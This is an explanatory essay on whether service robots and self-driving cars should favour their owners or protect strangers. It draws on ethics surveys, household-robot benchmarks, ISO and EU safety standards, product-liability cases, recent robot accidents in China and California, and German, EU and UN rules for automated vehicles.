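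The initiative's report of the results, *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink?*, shows whose answers depended on who owned the robot. Respondents could answer never, sometimes, often or always. Those who said "never" for a patient who owned the robot said the same for one who didn't. But almost half of those who said a robot should always obey a patient who owned it switched to "never" when somebody else owned it. For these people, the patient's right to a drink seems to have depended entirely on owning the robot. One wrote that people should be able to do "whatever they want with their property". Others wanted the robot to do what was best for the patient, and one proposed that it refuse once or twice and then give in.

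The initiative recruited its respondents by inviting readers of sites such as Robohub, so they were probably more interested in robots than most people. They were also judging whether an owner may use a robot to harm herself. Someone who thinks Emma may order a drink from her own robot might still object to Harriet having hers push ahead of other shoppers.

In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), Joanna Bryson, a signatory of the British principles, argues that robots are tools, that people own them completely and that all of a robot's goals come from people. By "slaves" she means servants that people own, and she insists that a robot can be a servant without being a person.

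Bryson uses ownership mainly to decide who is to blame. When a tool does damage, the fault ordinarily lies with its operator, or with the manufacturer if it was badly made. Nobody should be able to avoid responsibility by blaming the robot. On this view, owning Robbie makes Harriet responsible to the people Robbie hurts and does not entitle her to have Robbie hurt them. Bryson says our obligations are to society rather than to robots, and she doesn't suggest that a robot should protect only its owner.

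Bryson's view doesn't require Robbie to rescue anyone either, but it gives Harriet less reason to keep it away from danger. Bryson wants makers to back up each robot's memory elsewhere and mass-produce its body, so that nobody would hesitate between saving a robot and saving a human from a fire. If losing Robbie costs only money, society could compensate Harriet by replacing it. Russell agrees that robots should be expendable. He says that people don't generally have to give up their lives for others but that "we will certainly require" it of robots.

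Bryson also warns that automation can quietly lower the standard of service. When a train fails to stop at an unstaffed station early on a Sunday, nobody is there to apologise or find the passengers a taxi. Similarly, a human carrying Harriet's shopping home would probably have stopped for the man with the heart attack. If a robot that serves only her takes over the job, he loses a possible rescuer, though nobody intended that.

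### Serving several people at once

The mathematical work behind Russell's proposal still often leaves out everyone but the owner, including a passer-by who has a heart attack. In the basic model, called an assistance game, a human and a robot share a goal that only the human knows, so the robot has to work it out. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the standard version as having a single human and a single robot, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also studies one of each.

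*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models that controlled a simulated household robot through six invented weeks of home life. One week concentrated on requests that affected several people, such as two housemates' plan to hide a present from a third, and every model did worst in that week. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best overall, passed 77% of that week's episodes, against 83.5% across all six weeks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 71%, against 82%. The models were good at remembering what people had told them but worse at working out what each person knew or believed.

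The test also expects the robot to protect people from some dangers it didn't create. In one episode, a man tells the robot that a blue cup contains wine, and a small child who thinks it is juice asks for some. The robot has to refuse and also move the cup out of her reach. In the week devoted to safety, the robot's most common failure was trying to handle an emergency beyond its abilities without calling a responsible adult. Most of the people in these episodes are members of the household, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would treat a stranger.

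Designers who settle on a policy also need the robot to follow it. For *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) built 8,707 household scenes in which each possible action favours a different value. In one, the robot can mop up a spill that someone might slip on or comfort a woman who is crying. They tested ten models that roboticists use, most of them small. When told to prioritise a value that its usual choice didn't serve, a model picked a wrong action about 80% of the time, roughly the same rate as choosing at random. Training one of the models on such scenes raised its success in these cases from 18% to 78%.

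Leading models seem to need less help when the instruction is a simple rule about who comes first. Kim and colleagues gave seven of them household customs for the Korean New Year, such as serving elders before children, and then reversed the customs. The models had passed 57 cases under the original rules, and they passed 56 of those under the reversed ones. A maker could therefore probably get a leading model to put either the owner or the child first in situations this simple. However, serving dinner in the wrong order injures nobody, and the models did not have to choose between an owner's errand and a stranger's life.

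## Safety standards and liability law for service robots

Russell has to find a reason for Robbie to care about anyone besides Harriet. Engineers who write safety standards don't need one, because they start by asking whom a machine could hurt, regardless of who paid for it. Courts took longer to reach the same position. Well into the twentieth century, a person injured by a badly made product in Britain or the United States usually couldn't sue the manufacturer unless he had bought the product directly from it.

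ISO standards are voluntary, though a government or customer can require them. An EU regulation on machinery binds every company that sells machines in the EU. Liability law applies after an accident and determines who pays.

### Anyone the robot might hit

ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), sets safety requirements for personal care robots. Makers must consider the risk to every "safety-related object", a term that covers humans, domestic animals and property. The robot's purpose determines which animals and property count, but the definition sets no such condition for humans.

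The standard divides the space around a robot into zones. In the monitored space, the robot's sensors can detect a person. In the safeguarded space, detecting someone triggers a response, such as slowing down or changing course. In the protective stop space, the robot has to halt. None of this depends on whose home it is, so a visiting neighbour triggers the same stop as the owner.

ISO defines a "user" as either the robot's operator or the person who benefits from its service. Everyone else comes under "other exposed persons", and makers must take into account how these people differ in knowledge, experience and physical condition. Makers also have to plan for people who suddenly jump in front of the robot. The standard therefore covers bystanders even if they are untrained, careless or unaware of the robot.

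The 2014 edition mainly covers three types of robot. Mobile servant robots travel to fetch things or exchange information, physical assistant robots add to a person's strength, and person carriers transport people. The standard doesn't apply to toys, industrial robots, medical devices, flying or water-borne robots, military or public force robots, or robots that travel faster than 20 km/h.

Those exclusions are unfortunate for strangers in danger, because a robot that could catch up with a runaway pram, fly a rope to someone on a ledge or swim out to a drowning child would probably fall outside the standard. ISO notes that the standard's safety principles can still be useful for excluded robots, but the makers of those robots can't claim to comply with it.

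A second edition has been in preparation for years. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025 and still listed it as awaiting approval in June 2026. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), shows the main changes. The new edition would cover service robots in personal and professional use, instead of only personal care robots. It would add rules on cybersecurity and on robots that ride in lifts, expand the rules on wearable robots and drop those on person carriers.

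The 2024 draft keeps the 20 km/h ceiling and the exclusions for flying, swimming, military and public force robots. It also excludes cleaning robots, lawn mowers and some delivery vehicles that have their own standards. It limits its scope primarily to human safety and drops the earlier mention of pets and property. It sets no requirements for robots in road traffic or for carrying people. The draft would therefore cover the risk that the shopping robot at the tram stop bumps into someone on the pavement, but not how the robot should behave among cars and trams.

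### The EU's danger zones

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It is meant to protect "the health and safety of persons, in particular consumers and professional users", which emphasises two groups but does not exclude anyone else.

The technical annex defines a "danger zone" as any zone in or around a machine where a person's health or safety is at risk, and an "exposed person" as anyone wholly or partly inside one. The second definition is wide enough to include both a toddler and a burglar who puts his hand in the path of a robot's arm. An operator starting a machine must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, or the machine must not start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a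 warning and leave people time to get away.

The regulation has special requirements for autonomous mobile machinery, which travels and works without an operator constantly controlling it. Such a machine must either work in a zone enclosed by guards or carry devices that detect any human, domestic animal or other obstacle nearby that could create a risk. Some machines need both. A fence isn't practical in a restaurant or a living room, so service robots will mostly rely on detection.

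Several other requirements suit robots that work among strangers. Makers must prevent dangerous contact both where people work with machines and where they only share a space with them. Machines that learn must respond to people "adequately and appropriately", for example with words or gestures, but they have to explain their plans only to operators. The regulation also forbids a machine to drop anything it is holding, which rules out the first step in Susan Calvin's argument about how a robot could kill someone.

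However, the regulation may not cover home robots. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that already come under EU directives on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot vacuum is clearly such an appliance, but lawyers could dispute whether a humanoid that folds laundry is one. The two directives also protect people in general, so bystanders would still have some protection, but the directives' requirements for moving machinery are much less detailed.

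### How hard a robot may press on someone

Contact limits are the highest force and pressure a robot may put on a part of the human body. ISO first published a full set in 2016, in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, for industrial robots that share a workspace with people.

The pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz in Germany. Researchers pressed a small probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults, slowly increasing the force until each volunteer signalled that it had begun to hurt. ISO set its limit for each point at the 75th percentile of the results. About three quarters of the volunteers would have felt some pain at that pressure, but the onset of pain is well short of injury. The force limits come from a review of earlier research on injuries.

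The specification distinguishes between trapping a body part, for instance against a wall, and a brief impact after which the person can recoil. For most parts of the body, the force limits for a brief impact are twice those for trapping.

| Part of the body | Force limit if trapped | Pressure limit if trapped | Force limit in a brief impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 N | 120 N/cm² on the breastbone | 280 N |
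| Hand | 140 N | 200 N/cm² on the back of the dominant hand | 280 N |
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² on the jaw muscle | None, because robots should not strike the face |

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the body as a spring. If a robot of mass *m*ᵣ hits a body part of mass *m*ₕ and stiffness *k* at speed *v*, the peak force is

*F* = *v* × √(*μk*), where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*ᵣ + 1/*m*ₕ.

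For the chest, the specification uses a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. A light robot arm with a moving mass of 5 kg would have a *μ* of about 4.4 kg and reach the 280 N limit at 0.84 metres per second. The 4NE1, a two-legged robot from the German company Neura Robotics, weighs 80 kg according to Mint. If its full mass counted in a collision with a person's chest, *μ* would be about 27 kg and it would reach the limit at 0.34 metres per second. At a normal walking speed of 1.4 metres per second, the force would be about 1,140 N, four times the limit.

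That calculation is crude, since padding would soften the blow and a robot's joints can give way. Still, it suggests that a heavy robot can't protect bystanders just by being gentle when it hits them. If it moves at a useful speed, it has to notice people and slow down before it reaches them. (Catching or lifting someone raises further problems, because the robot then touches the person on purpose.)

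In 2025 ISO moved the best-known limits for safe contact between robots and people into the second part of ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots. The first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes service robots and consumer products because the public can have access to them.

Makers of service robots can use the numbers, but ISO 13482 requires them to show that figures from another source are appropriate. That is difficult for children and frail people because the Mainz volunteers were healthy adults. An 85-year-old with brittle bones might break a rib under a force that only hurts a factory worker. ISO acknowledged in 2014 that there were no complete, internationally recognised data on pain or injury from collisions, and said that future editions might include figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women.

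Children also differ from adults in height and weight. A robot arm that swings at the level of an adult's stomach can strike a small child in the face, where the specification allows no impact. The model's 40 kg chest weighs more than twice as much as a typical five-year-old. A lighter body moves away more easily, which lowers the force of the impact, but it is also easier to knock over. A cautious maker would have to assume that the nearest person might be a child and choose lower limits, which would make the robot slower for everyone.

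### From the buyer to the bystander

If these precautions fail, the injured person needs someone to claim against. Two American court decisions about cars were large steps towards giving bystanders a claim.

In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court ruled that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the people it can expect to use a product, if careless manufacture would make that product dangerous. Donald MacPherson was injured when the wooden spokes of a wheel on his Buick crumbled and the car collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and could have found the defect by inspecting it. Under the old rule, a manufacturer owed this duty only to its direct buyer, unless the product was inherently dangerous, such as poison. Buick's direct buyer was the dealer who sold MacPherson the car, and Judge Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that the dealer was the one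 person who almost certainly wouldn't be driving it.

MacPherson was a driver rather than a passer-by, and he still had to show that Buick had been careless. *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.* (1969) arose after Sandra Elmore's new car veered across the road and hit an oncoming one, apparently because its driveshaft had come loose. By then, California already let buyers and users claim for injuries from a defective product without proving carelessness. The state's supreme court extended that right to the people in the other car, and allowed claims against the retailer as well as the manufacturer.

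The court thought that bystanders "should be entitled to greater protection than the consumer or user" when their injuries are foreseeable, because a buyer can inspect a car or choose a reputable brand, while an oncoming driver has no say in which car was bought. This is nearly the reverse of the argument that a car should protect its owner because the owner paid for it. By the same reasoning, bystanders need the law's help more than a robot's owner, who had a chance to avoid buying a bad one.

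A 1985 European directive allowed injured bystanders to claim compensation from manufacturers. Its replacement, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. People, but not companies, can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property or loss of private data. The new directive counts software as a product, so a bystander could claim from the developer of the AI model that controls a robot as well as from the company that built its body.

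| Legal rule | Who can claim | From whom | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older American rule | The direct buyer, with exceptions for inherently dangerous products | The seller | Carelessness or a broken promise |
| *MacPherson* (New York, 1916) | People the manufacturer can expect to use the product | The manufacturer | Carelessness |
| *Elmore* (California, 1969) | Bystanders whose injuries are foreseeable | The manufacturer or retailer | A defect that caused the injury |
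| Directive 2024/2853 (EU) | Any natural person | The manufacturer of the product or a defective component, or the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU | A defect that caused the damage, though courts can sometimes presume this |

A man knocked down by a delivery robot has no access to its code or records. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume that the robot was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if the robot broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of injury. A violation of the Machinery Regulation would therefore help the man's case, even though he had no part in the robot's sale.

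These rules do not make the robot's owner or operator pay compensation. If a robot with no defect injures somebody because its operator used it badly, the victim has to claim under national law and usually has to prove that the operator was careless. The European Commission proposed making such claims easier when AI was involved, but dropped the proposal in 2025.

### Two kicks and a dance

Several recent accidents have involved people who had come to watch a robot or eat near one. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, has a June 2026 entry about a humanoid robot that kicked a boy in the abdomen at an amusement venue in Xinjiang, in western China. The robot, probably a G1 made by the Chinese company Unitree, was performing martial arts moves close to children and without clear barriers. According to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks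 Child In China, Video Viral*, the boy wasn't seriously hurt, but his mother complained that staff were slow to react.

The previous November, a robot injured a girl whose kindergarten class was visiting a science museum in Xiangyang, in central China. City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* reports that a staff member was steering the robot by remote control when it stepped forward and kicked her in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches. The museum said the operator, who worked for a contractor, had misjudged the safe distance.

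The EU's rules don't apply in China, but they help show what such rules would have required. Under them, both children would have counted as exposed persons. The Machinery Regulation requires control systems to be designed so that reasonably foreseeable human errors don't create danger, and misjudging a distance by remote control is a highly foreseeable error. At exhibitions, companies may show machines that don't yet comply, but they must take adequate measures to protect people. A rope a few metres from the robot would have been an inexpensive measure.

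ISO 13482 is less certain to apply. The 2014 edition is for personal care robots, so it may not cover a robot that performs kung fu for an audience. The second edition has a wider scope and probably would, unless the robot counts as a toy. A maker who followed the standard would have to address collisions, most obviously with a protective stop zone that extends at least as far as the robot can kick.

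Neither child's family had to have bought anything to claim compensation. China's Civil Code lets anyone injured by a defective product claim from its producer or seller. The girl's family could also claim from the contractor that employed the operator, the museum, which owed visitors a duty of care, and the kindergarten. Even so, more than nine months after the accident, the parties had reached no agreement. The contractor was offering 20,000 yuan, about $3,000, on top of medical costs, while the family wanted 150,000 yuan. In late August 2026, after the case had attracted wide attention, the contractor announced a settlement on undisclosed terms, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026), while the museum continued to put on robot shows.

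Early in 2026, a humanoid robot dancing for customers at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, began hitting a table and sent chopsticks and sauce flying, but hurt nobody. Three employees had to restrain it, according to Fox 11's *'Unstoppable' dancing robot causes chaos at California restaurant*. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*, Haidilao said that staff had brought the robot closer to the table than usual at a guest's request. However, an employee cited in Ngo's (2026) *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* said that somebody had accidentally switched on a more vigorous dance.

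If Haidilao's account is right, one customer's request put other people within reach of the robot's arms. If the robot had been defective and had burned a diner with hot broth, she could have claimed against its manufacturer under *Elmore*, whether or not she had asked for the dance. The manufacturer would reply that the robot worked as designed and that the restaurant put it in the wrong place. Her lawyer could answer that a restaurant robot should be able to operate safely near tables, and that a robot that can't sense what it is hitting is defectively designed. She would probably have to prove that the restaurant was careless to claim against it, because it used the robot but didn't sell it.

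The way the staff tried to stop the robot would help her case. Jacobs reports in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance* that one employee held on to the robot while looking at her phone, apparently searching for the controls in an app. The Machinery Regulation requires emergency stop controls that people can easily see, identify and reach. A diner at the next table could not easily see, identify or reach a control in an app on an employee's phone.

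### Robots that fall when they stop

An emergency stop is harder to design for a humanoid than for a factory arm. Most machines become safe when their power goes off, but a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore said that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you", Mint reports. If an emergency stop cut a robot's power while it was kicking a child, it might prevent the kick but cause the robot to fall on the child.

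ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance actively, whether on legs or wheels. It was a committee draft in June 2026, and the experts working on it expect to publish it by mid-2028. Meanwhile, manufacturers are trying to reduce the risk from falls. Neura's founder says that its 4NE1 robot will try to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, will collapse in on itself rather than topple. The California company Dexmate puts its robots on heavy wheeled bases instead of legs.

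The new standard won't cover the shows or the restaurant, though. ISO restricts it to industrial workplaces that bar or limit public access, and refers makers of other robots to standards such as ISO 13482. Factory workers, who can receive training and protective equipment, will therefore get detailed rules on falling humanoids written for their surroundings, while diners and schoolchildren will depend on the more general stability requirements for service robots. Starting with factories makes some sense because companies are putting many of their humanoids there first, but people are already meeting humanoids elsewhere.

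The research has a similar gap. Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards, which have lagged behind the technology.

China may move faster. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the country's industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for nine mandatory national standards for humanoids, including one on mechanical safety. Another, on ethical design, would give every robot a unique code that nobody can alter, which would serve much of the purpose of the register that Boden and colleagues suggested.

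### Safe robots that help nobody

These standards and laws are no-harm rules with a very wide scope, and none of them requires a robot to rescue anyone. ISO 13482 requires makers to look for hazards present in a particular robot, such as its battery, shape, movements and mistaken decisions, but not for outside dangers such as an oncoming tram. The standard defines a "safe state" as one in which the robot presents no impending hazard, so a robot that stands motionless beside a drowning child is in a safe state.

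Under the standard, makers must consider a robot's mistaken decisions, but only those that create a hazard. Ignoring the child would not qualify, because the water was there already. The requirement applies more plausibly to people whom the robot itself has put at risk, such as a stranger whose wheelchair it abandons in the road. A maker who followed the standard would have to prevent that.

The Machinery Regulation might even discourage rescue. When a machine's behaviour changes as it learns, its control system must not make it "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". If a maker defines the shopping robot's task as carrying groceries along the pavement, dropping the bags and reaching into the road for a stranger would go beyond both its task and its movement space. The maker could include emergencies in the definition, but leaving them out is simpler and cheaper than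 assessing the risks of every rescue the robot might attempt.

A human watching from a control room may not be able to help either. The regulation lets a supervisor monitor autonomous mobile machinery from a distance, but the supervisory controls may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position. This limit is meant to keep a distant person with a partial view from causing an accident. To send the robot after the woman at the tram stop, the supervisor would need a separate remote control that met the regulation's other requirements.

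Liability law leaves the same gap, except for products whose very purpose is to prevent damage. The new EU directive requires courts to consider any failure of such a product to fulfil that purpose. A smoke alarm that doesn't sound in a fire is defective even though it didn't start the fire. Similarly, if a company sold a robot as a lifeguard and it failed to detect a drowning swimmer, the swimmer could have a claim, even if he hadn't paid to use the pool.

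This is the closest any of these texts comes to a rescue rule, and it depends on the purpose for which the manufacturer chose to sell the robot. It also gives manufacturers a reason to promise less, because a company that advertises a robot as a rescuer exposes itself to claims whenever a rescue fails, while a competitor that sells the same machine as a towel carrier does not.

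## Self-driving cars: passengers against people outside

The draft standard for service robots does not cover road traffic, but a self-driving car is also a robot that has an owner and works among strangers. Researchers have measured what people want such a car to do when its passengers' safety conflicts with a stranger's, and Germany, the EU and the UN have since written rules for these cars.

In a family car, the passengers are usually the owner and the owner's relatives. A company typically owns and operates a driverless taxi, and the passenger is only a user. Pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles are bystanders in both cases.

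### What people approve of and what they would buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), later published in *Science* in June 2016, reported six online surveys of US residents. In most of the scenarios, a car could save pedestrians only by killing its own passenger.

| Survey | People | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
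| 2 | 451 | What if the sacrifice saves anywhere from 1 to 100 pedestrians? | 23% approved when it saved one, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely would you be to buy each kind of car, if a relative were riding with you? | Median of 50 out of 100 for a car that protects its passengers, 19 for one that minimises deaths |
| 4 | 267 | How would you divide 100 points among different ways of programming a car? | A car that kills its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 for morality, 50 as a car for others and 33 as a car to buy |
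| 5 | 376 | Should the law require the sacrifice? | Average agreement was below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Would you buy a car that the government had regulated in this way? | Median likelihood of 21 with the regulation, 59 without it |

Most participants thought it was morally better for a car to give passengers and people outside equal protection, but for themselves they preferred a car that puts its passengers first. They approved less of sacrificing passengers to save people outside when they imagined a relative on board, though their average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale.

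The 23% in the second survey may reflect a dislike of cars that change course without reducing the number of deaths, since the car had to swerve to kill its passenger. In the fourth survey, people also gave few points to a car that swerved into one pedestrian to save another. The 23% therefore may not show that people give passengers extra weight, even though an impartial car would have no reason to prefer one life to another.

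Bonnefon and colleagues call the pattern a social dilemma, meaning that everyone is tempted to do something that leaves everyone worse off if they all do it. Suppose a city of a million people, who all ride and walk equally often, has one forced choice a year between one passenger and ten pedestrians. If every car protects its passengers, ten people die, so each resident's yearly risk is ten in a million. If every car minimises deaths, the risk is one in a million. But a resident who switches to a protective car removes her own risk as a passenger, and the extra danger falls on other people when they walk. This is true whatever her neighbours drive, so everyone has a selfish reason to buy the car that makes the city more dangerous.

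Governments often solve such dilemmas by making everyone cooperate, for example by requiring vaccinations before children start school. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that if driverless cars prevent many ordinary crashes, and a rule about sacrificing passengers puts people off buying them, the delay could lead to more deaths than the rule prevents.

The surveys are better evidence of people's moral opinions than of what they would buy. In 2015 hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car or shopped for one, and Bonnefon and colleagues say that attitudes could change. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) also cautions against drawing early conclusions from public surveys, which may not reflect real situations. Driverless taxis have also changed who buys the car. A passenger doesn't choose the taxi's software, although she could avoid a company if she thought its cars might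 sacrifice her.

Later research has mostly confirmed the moral half of the result. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues had people drive a virtual car towards groups of pedestrians. In one condition, saving others meant sacrificing themselves. Participants generally spared as many people as possible, but they were in no real danger, so the experiment can't show what they would do if their own lives were at stake.

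Bonnefon's group also set up the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors to choose whom a driverless car should spare. In 2018 the group reported about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors strongly favoured saving more people and saving the young over the old, but only slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers. Their preference for the young conflicts with German and EU rules.

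### Mercedes and the person in the car

In October 2016, Mercedes-Benz appeared to side with its customers. Christoph von Hugo, its manager of driver assistance and active safety, told *Car and Driver* at the Paris Motor Show that if only one person can be saved with certainty, the car should "save the one in the car." Morris (2016) reported this in *Fortune* as a decision to protect the people in the car even if pedestrians had to die.

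Von Hugo's reason was the complexity of traffic, not that the passenger had paid. According to Slashdot's *When Mercedes-Benz Starts Selling Self-Driving Cars, It Will Prioritize Driver's Safety*, he argued that if a car sacrifices itself, what happens next to the people it has just spared is uncertain, so it should save those it is certain it can save.

That argument could hold for an impartial car in some cases. If swerving would probably kill the passenger and might not save the pedestrian, staying on course could give the better chance of fewer deaths. But uncertainty can also favour the person outside. A seat belt, airbags and the car's metal frame protect a passenger, so she may well survive hitting a wall at a speed that would kill a pedestrian. Bonnefon and colleagues give the example of a car that could avoid a motorcyclist by swerving into a wall, where the passenger has a better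 chance of surviving than the motorcyclist. A car that always favoured its passengers would still hit the motorcyclist.

Mercedes quickly called the quotation inaccurate and said that *Car and Driver* had left out some of von Hugo's words, according to Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*. Its parent company, Daimler, said that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh human lives against each other. That rules out a policy of preferring passengers, but it doesn't settle what the car should do when it can't avoid hitting somebody.

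### Whom the German rules protect

Germany's transport minister had already asked the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving to consider that question. The commission first met a week before *Car and Driver* published the interview. A former constitutional court judge chaired it, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, a Catholic bishop, the head of a consumer federation and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains twenty rules.

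Rule 7 puts human life ahead of animals and property. If a car can prevent an injury to a person by wrecking itself, it should do so. Rule 9 covers conflicts between people and has four parts:

- In an unavoidable accident, any distinction by personal features such as age, gender or physical condition is "strictly prohibited".
- Nobody may offset one victim against another.
- General programming that reduces the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
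- People involved in creating the risks of travel "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

The second and third parts seem to contradict each other, since a car that reduces the number of injuries may hit one person to avoid hitting several. The commission answers that before an accident, nobody knows who the victim will be, so a program that lowers every road user's risk equally is in everyone's interest, including that of the person it eventually hits. It compares this with vaccination, which protects people in general but harms a few whom nobody can identify in advance. Once particular people are in danger, however, the commission refuses to let a car sacrifice one to save several. It could not agree on what should happen if everyone involved is already in imminent danger and the car can save only some of them.

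The last part of Rule 9 comes closest to a rule about owners and strangers. Passengers benefit from the trip and help to create its risks, while a woman on the pavement does neither. If a lorry blocks the road, the car may not swerve into her to save its passengers. The Californian court reasoned similarly that bystanders deserve more protection because they had no say in which car was bought.

But the commission also says that the law can't oblige a car's user to give up her life for others. In its example, a car on a mountain road suddenly detects several children playing ahead and can avoid them only by driving over a cliff. Under Rule 9, the passenger must not sacrifice uninvolved people, but she has no duty to sacrifice herself either, and the car must still hit the children or go over the cliff. The commission concedes in Rule 8 that nobody can program a choice between lives that is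 beyond ethical question. It would rather have a car slow down before a bend.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving made part of this binding. A car's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority and, when it can't avoid endangering one person or another, must not weight them by personal characteristics. The law's clause on accident avoidance doesn't repeat the rule against sacrificing uninvolved people.

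### The EU and UN rules

Under the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), protecting people outside a fully automated vehicle "shall not be subordinated" to protecting those inside. The regulation also repeats the German ban on weighting people by personal characteristics. A carmaker therefore can't sell a fully automated vehicle in the EU that prioritizes its passengers over people outside, even if buyers might want one.

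The wording doesn't put people outside the car first, either. A car that gave everyone equal weight would comply, and apparently a car that favoured pedestrians would too. But under another provision, the car's strategy for avoiding or softening a collision should take account of how vulnerable the road users are. That doesn't conflict with the ban on weighting by personal characteristics if vulnerability means how badly a collision would hurt someone. A car may leave more room for a child on a bicycle because she could easily fall, but it may not treat her life as worth more than an old man's.

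The EU is stricter about cars that park themselves. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) limits them to 30 km/h and requires them to avoid every collision with people or obstacles in their path. They must keep a safe distance based on the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and respond to. The manufacturer specifies how small that is. If it chooses the size of a larger child, the safe distance might not protect a crawling toddler, though the duty to avoid collisions still covers the toddler.

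The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes two versions of the rules. One is a regulation that binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members, Japan and South Korea. The other is a template that each country in a wider group, which includes the United States and China, can choose whether to use.

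The binding version is not in force yet. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. It could therefore take effect at the end of January 2027.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the draft template's main requirements. The system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and if the system can't avoid one, it "shall aim to mitigate its severity". Neither phrase distinguishes passengers from other people. Severity could mean the total injury to everyone, the worst injury to anyone or the force of the impact, and each meaning could favour a different manoeuvre. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users too.

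| Rule | Key phrase | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| German ethics commission, 2017 | "must not sacrifice non-involved parties" | People who did not help create the risk, such as a pedestrian on the pavement |
| German law, 2021 | No weighting by personal characteristics | Everyone, whatever their age, sex or health |
| EU regulation, 2022 | "shall not be subordinated" | People outside the vehicle, at least as much as its passengers |
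| UN rules, adopted 2026 | "shall not cause a collision" | Everyone, with no stated order of priority |

### Speed and distance instead of forced choices

Many engineers think the debate about sacrifice misses the point, because a car can almost never determine that it must kill one person or another. Bonnefon and colleagues accept that such cases are unlikely, and that their surveys unrealistically treated every outcome as certain. The German commission noted in 2017 that no car had enough information to predict reliably how badly an accident would hurt each person. A car that could detect a fatal choice several seconds ahead would usually have time to brake.

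However, a car constantly makes smaller choices that shift risk from one person to another. Suppose it comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road with oncoming traffic. The further out it moves to pass her, the less likely it is to hit her and the more likely it is to hit an oncoming lorry. The table gives invented numbers of serious injuries per 100 million such manoeuvres.

| What the car does | Cyclists injured | Passengers injured | Total |
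|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 1 metre away | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| Passes 1.5 metres away | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Passes 2 metres away | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Waits for a gap in the traffic, then passes 2 metres away | 3 | 1 | 4 |

An impartial car that can't wait passes the cyclist at 1.5 metres. A car that gives its passengers more than 3.5 times as much weight as the cyclist passes at 1 metre. This is the partial loyalty that Russell considered for Harriet's robot, and nobody would notice it on a single trip. The car isn't selecting a particular person to harm, and nearly every cyclist it passes is unhurt. But over 100 million manoeuvres, passing closer prevents injuries to two passengers and injures seven more cyclists.

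Waiting is the safest choice overall, and its only disadvantage for passengers, compared with passing at 1 metre, is that they arrive later. Much of the conflict between passengers and strangers is therefore about time. An impatient owner might accept a few seconds' delay for a cyclist more readily than a policy of sacrificing the owner's life, so delay is a more promising thing to regulate.

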